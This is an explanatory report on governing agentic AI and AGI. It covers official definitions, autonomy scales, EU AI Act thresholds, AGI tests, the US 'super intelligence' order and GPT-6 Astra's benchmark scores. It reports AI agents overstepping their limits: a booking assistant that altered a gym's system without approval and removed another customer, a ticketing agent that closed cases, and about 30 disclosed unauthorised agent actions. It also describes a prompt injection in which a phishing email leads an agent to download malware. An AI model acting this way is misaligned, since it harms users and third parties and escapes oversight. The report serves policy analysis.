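# Governing agentic AI and artificial general intelligence: guidance beyond the rules for generative AI

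## From systems that generate content to systems that act

Agentic AI systems plan and carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, with limited human supervision. Each contains one or more AI agents, which take in information from their environment and act on it to reach a goal. An agent might read a customer's complaint and issue the refund, or find and fix a fault in a program, then install the repaired version. Generative AI produces text, images or code in response to a request, and the user carries out any further steps.

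Governments first wrote guidance for generative AI, with a person at the keyboard in mind. Since January 2026, authorities in Singapore, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have issued guidance for agents. A related debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and about the companies that build the most capable general models. The two debates overlap because the same few models can run an office assistant and be central to arguments about AGI. The guidance on agents, though, mostly concerns products that organisations already use.

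### The model and the harness

Both kinds of system run on a model, usually a large language model (LLM). The organisation that builds and trains the model is its developer. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, the developer trains the model on a large volume of data, much of it from the internet, and the model then responds to a prompt with content that is statistically likely to answer it, for example by predicting the next word in a sentence. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text, so it cannot send an email or open a file.

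The rest comes from the harness: the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. Official documents don't always use the word, but they describe the thing. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with five partner agencies, a diagram of an agentic system shows external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows alongside the model. What links the model to the tools is the tool call, and it works roughly like this:

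1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. For an email tool, the description covers what the tool does and which details it needs: recipient, subject, text.
2. The model produces either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details.
3. The harness reads the tool call and, if its rules allow, runs the matching piece of conventional software. At this point something happens outside the conversation: a message leaves, a record changes.
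4. The harness adds the result (a confirmation, say, or an error) to the text so far and passes everything back to the model, which produces the next answer or the next call.

The cycle runs until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. In background notes on agentic AI for its own agencies, the Australian Government describes the same loop as "perceive, reason and act". It adds that an agentic system can either return its output after completing an action or queue the action for a person's approval.

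The Government of Canada lists writing an invitation to a team-building event among the low-risk uses of generative AI. An official asks a chatbot for the invitation, reads it, corrects the room number, pastes it into an email and sends it. If the same model is connected to a harness with an email tool and access to the staff address book, the same request can produce the same text, but the harness sends it to forty people with the wrong room number. The model is unchanged, but it now has extra software and permission to use a mailbox. A cautious designer could have the harness hold the message until the official approves it, so that the official could again correct mistakes before it is sent.

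The same model can therefore be generative or agentic, depending on what surrounds it, and testing the model alone reveals little about what an agent built on it can do. Some of the newest guidance reflects this. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, the American incident response practices of October 2026 treat the model, the harness, the host machine and the network as separate layers to monitor. The executive would add the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. A security vendor has an obvious interest in longer lists of things to secure, but the addition fits the email example, where the agent's ability to act depended partly on its mailbox permission.

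### What guidance for generative AI relies on

Canada is a convenient example because its government has written a guide for each kind of system. The guide on generative AI came first. The federal chief information officer sent departments the original version, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), on 6 September 2023, and a second version has since replaced it. At its centre are six principles from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the body that sets administrative policy for the federal government. Their initials spell FASTER:

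- Fair: content does not include or amplify bias, and it meets obligations on human rights, accessibility and fair procedure.
- Accountable: users take responsibility for the content and its effects, which includes making sure that it is accurate, legal and ethical. Institutions set up monitoring and oversight.
- Secure: the tool suits the security classification of the information, and personal information stays protected.
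- Transparent: users identify content that they produced with generative AI, and institutions tell people when they are dealing with an AI tool.
- Educated: users learn what the tools do well and badly, how to write prompts and how to spot weak output.
- Relevant: the tool meets a real need, and the institution has considered the environmental cost and whether AI suits the task at all.

In daily work, public servants should label generated content and review it every time, even if the system seems reliable. They should not use content whose quality they can't confirm. They must keep personal information out of publicly available tools because the supplier might store a copy, which the Government of Canada regards as an unlawful disclosure. An official who drafts an email or a briefing note with such a tool must make sure the text is accurate, non-partisan and unbiased, and must tell management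 about the tool.

The rule on personal information applies before the model produces anything. Nearly all the others apply between the output and its use, and they work only because somebody reads the output before it is used. In one of the guide's examples, editing a document that will go through further reviews and approvals counts as low-risk, presumably because more people will read it before it is used. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make the same assumption when they describe the output of generative AI as content for "human use or action".

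Canada's generative AI guide also covers chatbots that answer the public directly, with no official reviewing the reply first. It classes them as higher-risk and recommends testing them before launch, monitoring them afterwards, telling users they are dealing with AI, and pausing them if they perform badly. A separate federal instrument, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, covers systems that make or inform administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, and requires a formal impact assessment. So some safeguards for systems whose output no official reviews existed before guidance on agents. But a chatbot still only produces text, which the client can question or check with the office.

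Readers miss things too. The Government of Canada warns of automation bias, people's tendency to favour an automated result even when other evidence contradicts it. But even a careless reader limits how quickly output is sent, without the guidance having to require it. An official who glances at every email before it goes out can send only as many as one person has time to look at.

### From describing to doing

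The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Treasury Board Secretariat on 22 May 2026, says that generative AI "may describe what should be done", while agentic AI "can attempt to do it". It illustrates the transition with four levels of autonomy in scheduling a meeting. At the first, software suggests times, and a person picks one and sends the invitations. At the second, the system proposes a time and drafts the invitation for approval. At the third, a person gives a general instruction, to meet Marc, Lisa and Darren next week, and the system books the meeting, logs what it did and notifies the user. At the fourth, the system watches for changes in people's availability, proposes a new time or moves the meeting itself within set limits, and refers exceptions to a person.

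Capability increases steadily from level to level, as the guide suggests, but oversight changes abruptly between the second and third levels. From the third level on, a person no longer sees the invitation before Marc does, and instead learns about it from a notification.

The Government of Canada keeps the FASTER principles for agents and adds two more: bounded autonomy, meaning explicit limits on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope, and recoverability, meaning that people can pause or stop an agent and undo or correct its effects. One of its illustrative cases shows why the older principles are not enough on their own. A department sets up an agent to draft replies to service requests and route them to the right team. The designers intend it only to draft. But some reply and routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a request as resolved, so during a busy period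 the agent starts to close cases, and some clients receive incomplete service. A reviewer could have found every draft well written and still missed the problem, because it arose from what the ticketing system did with the drafts.

A real case from August 2026 has the same structure. ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the agent achieved what its user had requested, but by a route the user had not explicitly approved. Checking only whether the agent fulfilled the request would miss the harm to the other customer.

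Attackers can also gain more when a system can act. Prompt injection, the practice of hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, can corrupt a chatbot's summary, but a careful reader may notice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agentic case in which a malicious prompt inside a phishing email leads an agent that monitors the inbox to download malware. Ordinary errors also spread further. OSFI, Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, warns in *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that an agent can act on a model's false output and set off further steps that no one has validated.

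It is harder to say how much of this has reached ordinary workplaces. The best official figures come from finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK, published a survey in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that most of those agents supported decisions that people still made and carried out. The results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Even so, they suggest that "agent" often means something near the second level of the meeting example, and that many organisations, for now, still have a person who reads the output before acting on it.

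### The guidance so far, by date

Several of the documents on agents have been described as the first of their kind, at least one of them wrongly. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information called its framework the first in the world to offer enterprises a comprehensive guide. Nine months later, in *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the National Law Review described a document from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the first government effort on the risks of agentic AI. It cannot have been the first, because two of those agencies had already signed joint guidance that New Zealand's NCSC, in its notice of *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), dates to 1 May.

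None of the documents makes new law. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), issued by the country's information and media regulator, IMDA, is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The American practices are also voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The FCA's guidance has stronger backing because the regulator can enforce the rules that already bind its firms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* lists fines, bans on individuals, public censure and prosecution among the FCA's powers.

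The table also includes design principles for agents' digital identities, which NIST published on its blog and Biometric Update covered in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The title of the October practices uses US federal terminology. Since an executive order of September 2026, federal agencies have written "super intelligence" where others write "artificial intelligence".

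| Date | Document | Audience | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2026; version 1.5 in May | IMDA (Singapore), Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary; existing liability remains |
| 1 May 2026 | Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the US (two), Canada, New Zealand and the UK, Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Recommendations |
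| 22 May 2026 | Government of Canada, Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence | Federal departments and agencies | Guidance; existing federal directives still apply |
| July 2026 | OSFI (Canada), bulletin on generative and agentic AI | Financial institutions | Suggested practices under existing guidelines |
| 16 October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA (US), Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Voluntary |
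| 27 October 2026 | NIST (US), Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems | Agencies and enterprises that deploy agents | None; a starting blueprint |
| 24 November 2026 | FCA (UK), guidance on agentic AI in financial services | Regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms | Existing rules, with penalties |

Most rows address deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work or services, but the October practices chiefly address developers and evaluators. TechRadar's contributor objects that this leaves out the people affected by what agents do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents in training or evaluation between July and October 2026. By the contributor's estimate, about half reached an outside party, none of which was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The FCA has begun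 to fill the gap in its own field. It expects firms to prepare for customers who use an agent to act for them, as The Paypers reported in *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A bank would need to establish whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do.

More guidance will follow, since the FCA has promised regular updates and NIST plans detailed practice guides. Whatever their date and legal force, such documents have to address three issues that guidance for generative AI could mostly leave to the person reading the draft. The first is which systems they cover, when one setting in a harness can turn a drafting tool into one that acts. The second is who is responsible for an action when one company trained the model, another built the harness and a third switched it on. The third is how people keep control of a system when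 they see its work only afterwards or not at all.

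## What counts as an agentic AI system

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" in different senses since the 1970s, and it still has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents two current descriptions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. Software that files a tax return by following a fixed sequence of steps could meet OpenAI's description but would not meet Anthropic's, because a programmer chose the steps.

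When researchers use "agentic" loosely, it mostly makes their experiments hard to compare. The definition has more direct effects in official guidance, where it determines which systems a department has to log, limit and supervise.

### Four official definitions

The Government of Canada defines an AI agent as a system that can perceive its environment and act on it, often autonomously, to achieve specific goals, and that adapts its behaviour as circumstances change. It defines agentic AI as systems of one or more coordinated agents that break down tasks, use external tools and pursue goals over extended periods with limited human supervision. Singapore's IMDA sees no consensus on a definition and lists common features instead: some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps, toward a goal the user has defined.

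According to the European Commission's AI Act help page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent must at least be able to process input from its environment and act on it. The Commission presents this as common ground and notes that the term has no legal definition, but considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents. In the United States, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines agentic systems as those that take in information about their surroundings and act there "autonomously" to reach a goal someone has specified.

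| Clause | Government of Canada | IMDA | European Commission | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in information | Yes | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| Acts | Yes | Yes, including web searches | Yes, including function calls | Yes |
| Has a goal | Yes | Yes, set by the user | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Plans | Agentic AI breaks down tasks | Yes, to some degree | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but actions are "discretionary" |
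| Has memory | Not mentioned | Optional | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Several agents | One or more in the text, several in the glossary | One or more | One sense of "agentic AI" | Possible |
| Supervision | Limited, for agentic AI | Varies with the design | Not mentioned | Acts "autonomously" |

Action is the most consistent element across the four texts, and three of them also include a goal. Without a goal requirement, the Commission's minimum would cover a camera system that recognises an employee's face and unlocks a door, which few people would call an agent.

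None of the four requires memory, and only Canada's includes adaptation in its definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent give both more weight, treating being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time, which depends partly on memory. That suits research, where a system can score high on one dimension and low on another, but a department needs a cutoff to decide whether a guide applies.

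Canada's guide defines agentic AI in two slightly different ways. Its main text allows for a single agent, but its glossary mentions only multiple agents. Read strictly, the glossary would exclude a single agent that books meetings, which is the guide's leading example. The difference matters little in practice, because the guide applies its principles to AI agents whether they work alone or together.

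### Four meanings of "autonomy"

Definitions that include "autonomously" or "limited supervision" are ambiguous because "autonomy" can mean a system's capability, its freedom to choose how it does a task, the authority it has been given, or the absence of supervision.

For an agent that books business travel, capability is whether it can find a workable itinerary and complete the airline's form. Freedom of means is whether it may choose between the train and the plane or has to follow a written procedure. Its authority includes the spending limit on the company card, and supervision depends on whether anyone sees the booking before the agent pays. The employer can raise the spending limit without making the agent more capable, or require approval for every ticket without restricting how the agent searches.

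*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This is different from how much the agent can do. In the paper's example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy because it can run unsupervised in the background all day, but it can do very little. An agent that has many tools but checks with its user before going further can do more, with less autonomy.

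IMDA draws a similar distinction between an agent's action space (the tools, systems and data it can reach, and what it can do with them) and its autonomy. But its definition of autonomy covers both how detailed the agent's instructions are and how closely people are involved, so it doesn't separate freedom to choose methods from lack of supervision. Biometric Update reported that the American design principles for agents' digital identities separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. This matters for security because, if an agent's plan could widen its permissions, an attacker who changed the plan would gain those permissions too.

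Agents differ from earlier software in that they can choose how to reach a goal. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy from solution autonomy. Only the human user has goal autonomy, which is the freedom to decide what to achieve. The user grants the agent solution autonomy, which is the freedom to decide how to achieve it. The agent can revise its approach as new information arrives and can bring in tools or other agents. Its actions can therefore surprise the user even when the goal was clear.

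The Australian gym case fits this well. The user wanted a place in a class, and the means the assistant chose to get it harmed the other customer. The case also shows how much depends on how people state a goal. A user who asks for "a place in the class, by the gym's normal booking process" keeps part of the choice of means. When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent sets the second one's goal. Reed and colleagues' claim that goals stay with people therefore holds for the system as a whole, but not for every agent inside it.

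### Scales of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, so several authorities and researchers grade it. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. It also cites the levels of driving automation from SAE, an engineering standards body, as evidence that regulation can be based on such a scale.

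Canada labels the four levels of its meeting example assistive, semi-autonomous, high autonomy and adaptive autonomy. The semi-autonomous system does more of the work than the assistive one, the high-autonomy system is allowed to send invitations without prior approval, and the adaptive system also acts without a new request. However, the adaptive system refers exceptions to a person, so difficult cases may get more supervision than they would at the high-autonomy level.

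The guide describes the semi-autonomous system as "more capable" than the assistive one. It needn't be. Feng and colleagues hold the model, the tools and the request constant and change only the user's role. In their running example, someone asks for help to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

1. As an operator, the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
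2. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted, shares out the tasks and can take over any of them.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback while the agent leads. The user can pause the work and request changes but may be unable to take control.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants confirmation of a consequential step.
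5. As an observer, the user receives a finished report. Along the way the user can read the activity log or press an emergency stop, and nothing else.

The two scales rank autonomy differently. Canada's high-autonomy scheduler books the meeting and then notifies the user, who is roughly an observer. Its adaptive scheduler, one level higher, refers exceptions to a person, who acts as an approver. On Feng and colleagues' scale, Canada's highest level is therefore less autonomous than the one below it. A contract or policy that permits "level 3 agents" would mean quite different things under the two scales.

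IMDA condenses the five roles into four degrees of human involvement and ties them to particular actions. An agent might need approval to delete a database or make a payment above a set amount, but not to make smaller payments. Setting the degree for each action seems more useful to a deployer than giving the whole agent a single grade, because people can supervise the same agent closely for some actions and barely for others.

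A high level of autonomy doesn't always mean high risk. The TrustX framework adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises, which is a sensible default. But the calculator agent would rank near the top of the scale and could do little damage. IMDA therefore assesses autonomy together with the range of an agent's actions and whether people can reverse them.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. Testers would first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, a helper would give approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent reached that rate. The help required would indicate the level. But an agent may need help because its developer made it stop and ask, or because it is bad at the task. The success rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so an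 incompetent agent could get the same low rating as a cautious one. Testers would have to tell them apart using the records of each session, which the proposal also calls for.

### Five borderline cases

The definitions agree about an agent that books travel from start to finish, but differ on systems that have only some of its features. The table applies each text's wording to five such systems. None of the authorities has ruled on all five.

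| System | Government of Canada | IMDA | European Commission | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed automation script | Probably not | Outside the framework's focus | Probably not | No |
| Chatbot that searches the web | Borderline | Yes, if it plans several steps | Yes | Yes |
| Coding assistant with approvals off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommender whose advice staff always follow | No | No | No | No |
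| Chain of narrow tools that decides a benefit claim | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |

Suppose a script runs every night, reads new invoices and pays those that match a purchase order. It takes in information, acts and serves a purpose, but it does not choose how to achieve that purpose. IMDA accepts that agents with deterministic rules exist and focuses on those that use generative models. Leaving the script out makes sense insofar as an engineer can read it and predict what it will do, but *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that thousands of intersecting rules can become impossible for anyone to follow. A faulty script can also pay the wrong supplier as quickly as an agent could, so the organisation has to rely on its ordinary financial and software controls.

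A chatbot that searches the web blurs the distinction press coverage often makes between agents and chatbots. IMDA gives a web search as an example of an action, and the Commission gives function calls, which would include one. American officials' wording has varied. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, an earlier request for comments described agent systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. A search changes almost nothing in the world, so it fits that description poorly. The October definition doesn't require real-world effects and would include the chatbot, although the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks.

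Including the chatbot has some merit, because the pages it reads may contain prompt injections and its search terms may reveal confidential information to an outside company. Still, a full set of approvals and recovery plans would be excessive for a system that can only read.

While a person must approve every command, the coding assistant arguably has more than "limited" supervision and doesn't act "autonomously", so the Canadian definition of agentic AI and the American definition of an agent might both exclude it. IMDA and the Commission would probably include it with or without approvals. Under the Canadian and American definitions, an employee who switches off approvals could bring the assistant into scope without anyone else in the organisation knowing. A deployer can avoid this by classifying the tool by the loosest setting users can select.

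The recommender never acts, so it falls outside all four. But if it ranks grant applications and officials always fund the ones at the top, the effect on applicants is the same as if it made the decision. Reed and colleagues argue that legal responsibility is unchanged, because in theory a person still decides, and that organisations have to use training and procedures to guard against rubber-stamping. The Government of Canada warns that employees under pressure of work may begin to treat rankings as decisions. It also tells departments to check whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies, since it covers systems that only inform a decision.

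In the benefits case, one program reads the claimant's form, a model estimates the risk of fraud, a set of rules calculates entitlement, and a script sends a payment or a refusal. This resembles what IMDA calls a sequential multi-agent system, in which each agent's output becomes the next one's input. But none of these components makes plans, and people fixed their order in advance. The system as a whole does perceive and act without supervision, so it is unclear whether it meets the broader definitions.

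It can do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may discriminate against women who take maternity leave. An agency that relied only on guidance for agents could miss what may be the most consequential of the five systems.

### What a scope rule could turn on

A rule could define its scope by what a system is, what it may do or where an organisation uses it. The argument for the first option is that agentic systems pose distinctive problems. When a language model chooses how to reach a goal, testers have to check for unexpected routes and for obedience to hidden instructions, neither of which arises in the same way with a fixed script. Developers and buyers can also use technical documentation to decide whether the rule covers a system before switching it on. Rystrøm and colleagues would make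 a technical distinction only where it affects something that matters to the public, such as whether officials can explain a decision or answer for it, and they treat agentic systems as a separate class on that basis. However, a definition based on technology leaves out the benefits chain.

A rule based on what the system is allowed to do is more closely tied to how damage happens. An agent with read-only access to a calendar can't empty a bank account, however capable its model is. The deployer can list the agent's tools and accounts, and the same test covers a simple script with authority to make payments. The test doesn't cover the recommender at all, and it works less well for computer-use agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard. IMDA notes that these agents can take any action a person can take with a computer and browser, so a list of tools is of little use unless the organisation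 also restricts the accounts and websites they can reach.

Where an organisation uses a system often matters most to the people affected. Someone who loses a benefit needs reasons and a way to appeal, whatever software produced the refusal. The EU AI Act's risk tiers follow this approach, which covers both the recommender and the benefits chain. Rystrøm and colleagues object that one tier can include both a predictive policing model and a hospital triage assistant, although the two differ in how officials can explain them and in how bias enters. A general office assistant has no single use to classify, and a gym's booking system would probably not appear on any list of high-risk settings.

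These tests suit different duties. Rights to reasons and appeals should depend on how the system is used, and specialised testing on its technology. For the everyday controls in guidance for deployers, permissions are the best starting point, because the deployer sets them and can check them again when they change. The agent in Canada's ticketing example was designed as a drafting tool, but it could also close cases. Its designers could have discovered this only by checking what its actions did in the ticketing system.

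## General-purpose AI, artificial general intelligence and "super intelligence"

Deployers can classify an agent by its permissions, but developers train a model before they know which tools and accounts their customers will connect to it. Rules for developers therefore tend to start from the model's generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can perform and how well.

Generality and agency are separate properties. A program that plays Go online is agentic because it perceives the board, plans and acts to win, but it can do nothing else. A language model without tools is general enough to answer questions on contract law, chemistry and Portuguese grammar, but it only produces text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is both general and agentic when connected to software that lets it operate a computer. The two properties cause different problems. Agency matters most when nobody checks an output before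 it takes effect. Generality makes a model's uses hard to foresee, and a flaw in a general model can affect every product built on it.

### General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

Under Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, an AI model is general-purpose (GPAI), regardless of how the developer sells it, if it displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A model doesn't have to match human performance or be able to act, so the language model without tools qualifies, while the Go program is excluded because it lacks generality.

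The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer an indicative cutoff for "significant generality". A model normally meets it if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude a model trained with that much computation if it can only transcribe speech.

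The Act also has a higher class, GPAI models with systemic risk, whose developers must assess and reduce large-scale dangers. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard moves as the technology improves, so the Act adds a fixed number: it presumes high-impact capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A common estimate for a language model is

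C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data comes to 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If the developer doubles the data, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

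The developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence about the particular model. The Commission, for its part, can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data;
- (c) the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
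- (e) benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
- (f) its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The definition of a GPAI model therefore does not include agency, but agency can help move a model into the higher class. The European Commission notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive under point (e). This is hard to apply because the tools usually belong to the harness, which a different company may have built. Two identical models could be assessed quite differently under point (e), depending on which products the Commission examined.

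### Definitions of AGI and how to test them

AGI has no comparable legal definition. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a passage quoted in EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*. This definition requires both generality and agency, so a system that gave brilliant advice but could never act alone would not qualify. Testing a system against it would require a list of economically valuable work, a way to weight that work, and a decision on whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones, none of which the Charter provides. OpenAI's GDPval evaluation partly addresses this by setting tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, but doing those tasks well does not show that a system could do the whole job.

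*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems separately on performance, generality and autonomy. It grades performance against skilled adults. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. Below these is "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person. A system earns a general rating at a given level if it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI and found no example of competent AGI. Autonomy has its own scale, so a highly capable system can still rate low on autonomy if people choose to use it only as a tool. The scheme still lacks an agreed set of tasks, and the paper proposed that researchers build one and keep updating it.

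*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the definition closest to an exam. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. Each ability is worth ten points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, and both got zero for storing long-term memories. Equal weights prevent a developer from making up for missing memory with better mathematics, though some psychologists might dispute this weighting. The definition doesn't require a system to take any action in the world.

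In its 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute used a much more demanding standard, under which AI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that surpassed leading accountants, translators and programmers but was only an ordinary psychotherapist would fail. The median expert expected AI to meet this standard in 2050, assuming it does so this century. Someone using OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work" could give a date decades earlier and still agree with those experts about how fast the technology will improve.

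### "Super intelligence" as a federal term

As Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a theoretical AI, a stage beyond AGI, that surpasses people in every cognitive domain. *Levels of AGI* ranks it as the highest level. When President Trump began using the phrase for AI in general, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that it already had a technical meaning.

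On 29 September 2026 the president made his use of "Super Intelligence" official with Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. Agencies need not change earlier regulations, contracts or presidential actions.

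Donald Trump's order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, justifies the new name "Super Intelligence" in its first section by the abilities of "today's frontier systems". But its third section applies the name to everything that the existing statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), calls artificial intelligence. That includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have defined, such as spam filters. The order therefore changes the label without creating a category of more capable systems. The newspaper attributes the change to an attempt to improve public opinion of AI.

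The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), finds that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private parties and carries no penalty. But on 8 October the president posted that the White House regards anyone who keeps the old term as "THE ENEMY", without naming any consequence. The firm advises companies to consider their wording in bids and filings, and suggests they may want to keep the old term when citing existing laws and contracts.

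American guidance now uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI systems in general, including those that organisations already run. MeriTalk quotes a NIST workshop report's warning that traditional incident response "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI", which a reader in Ottawa or Brussels could take to be about machines beyond human control. Institutions have changed their names too. ExecutiveGov refers to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The title of the October practices on incidents in training and evaluation likewise doesn't indicate how capable a system must be, so readers have to check the text.

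In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey describes the result as a terminology challenge for governance programmes. For example, a compliance team that searches federal websites for "artificial intelligence" will miss new material. The older sense is also still used in Congress. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, by Landes, reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, which would cover even spam filters under the executive branch's definition.

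The meaning of "SI" may change again. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities described in the order's first section. It does not specify whether the proposal will be public, and only Congress can enact it. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, "SI" would mean all AI in federal documents from the autumn of 2026 but only the most capable systems in later laws.

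### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press conference, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on this as the time when someone created AGI, and added, "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the chipmaker that had supplied the hardware, declared that AGI had arrived.

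The main evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 abstract, game-like environments that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. In the adapter run, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

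The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does. With both at the "high" setting, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%, and with both at the maximum, 62.7% and 98.6%. The harness accounts for most of the difference, but not for exactly 37 points.

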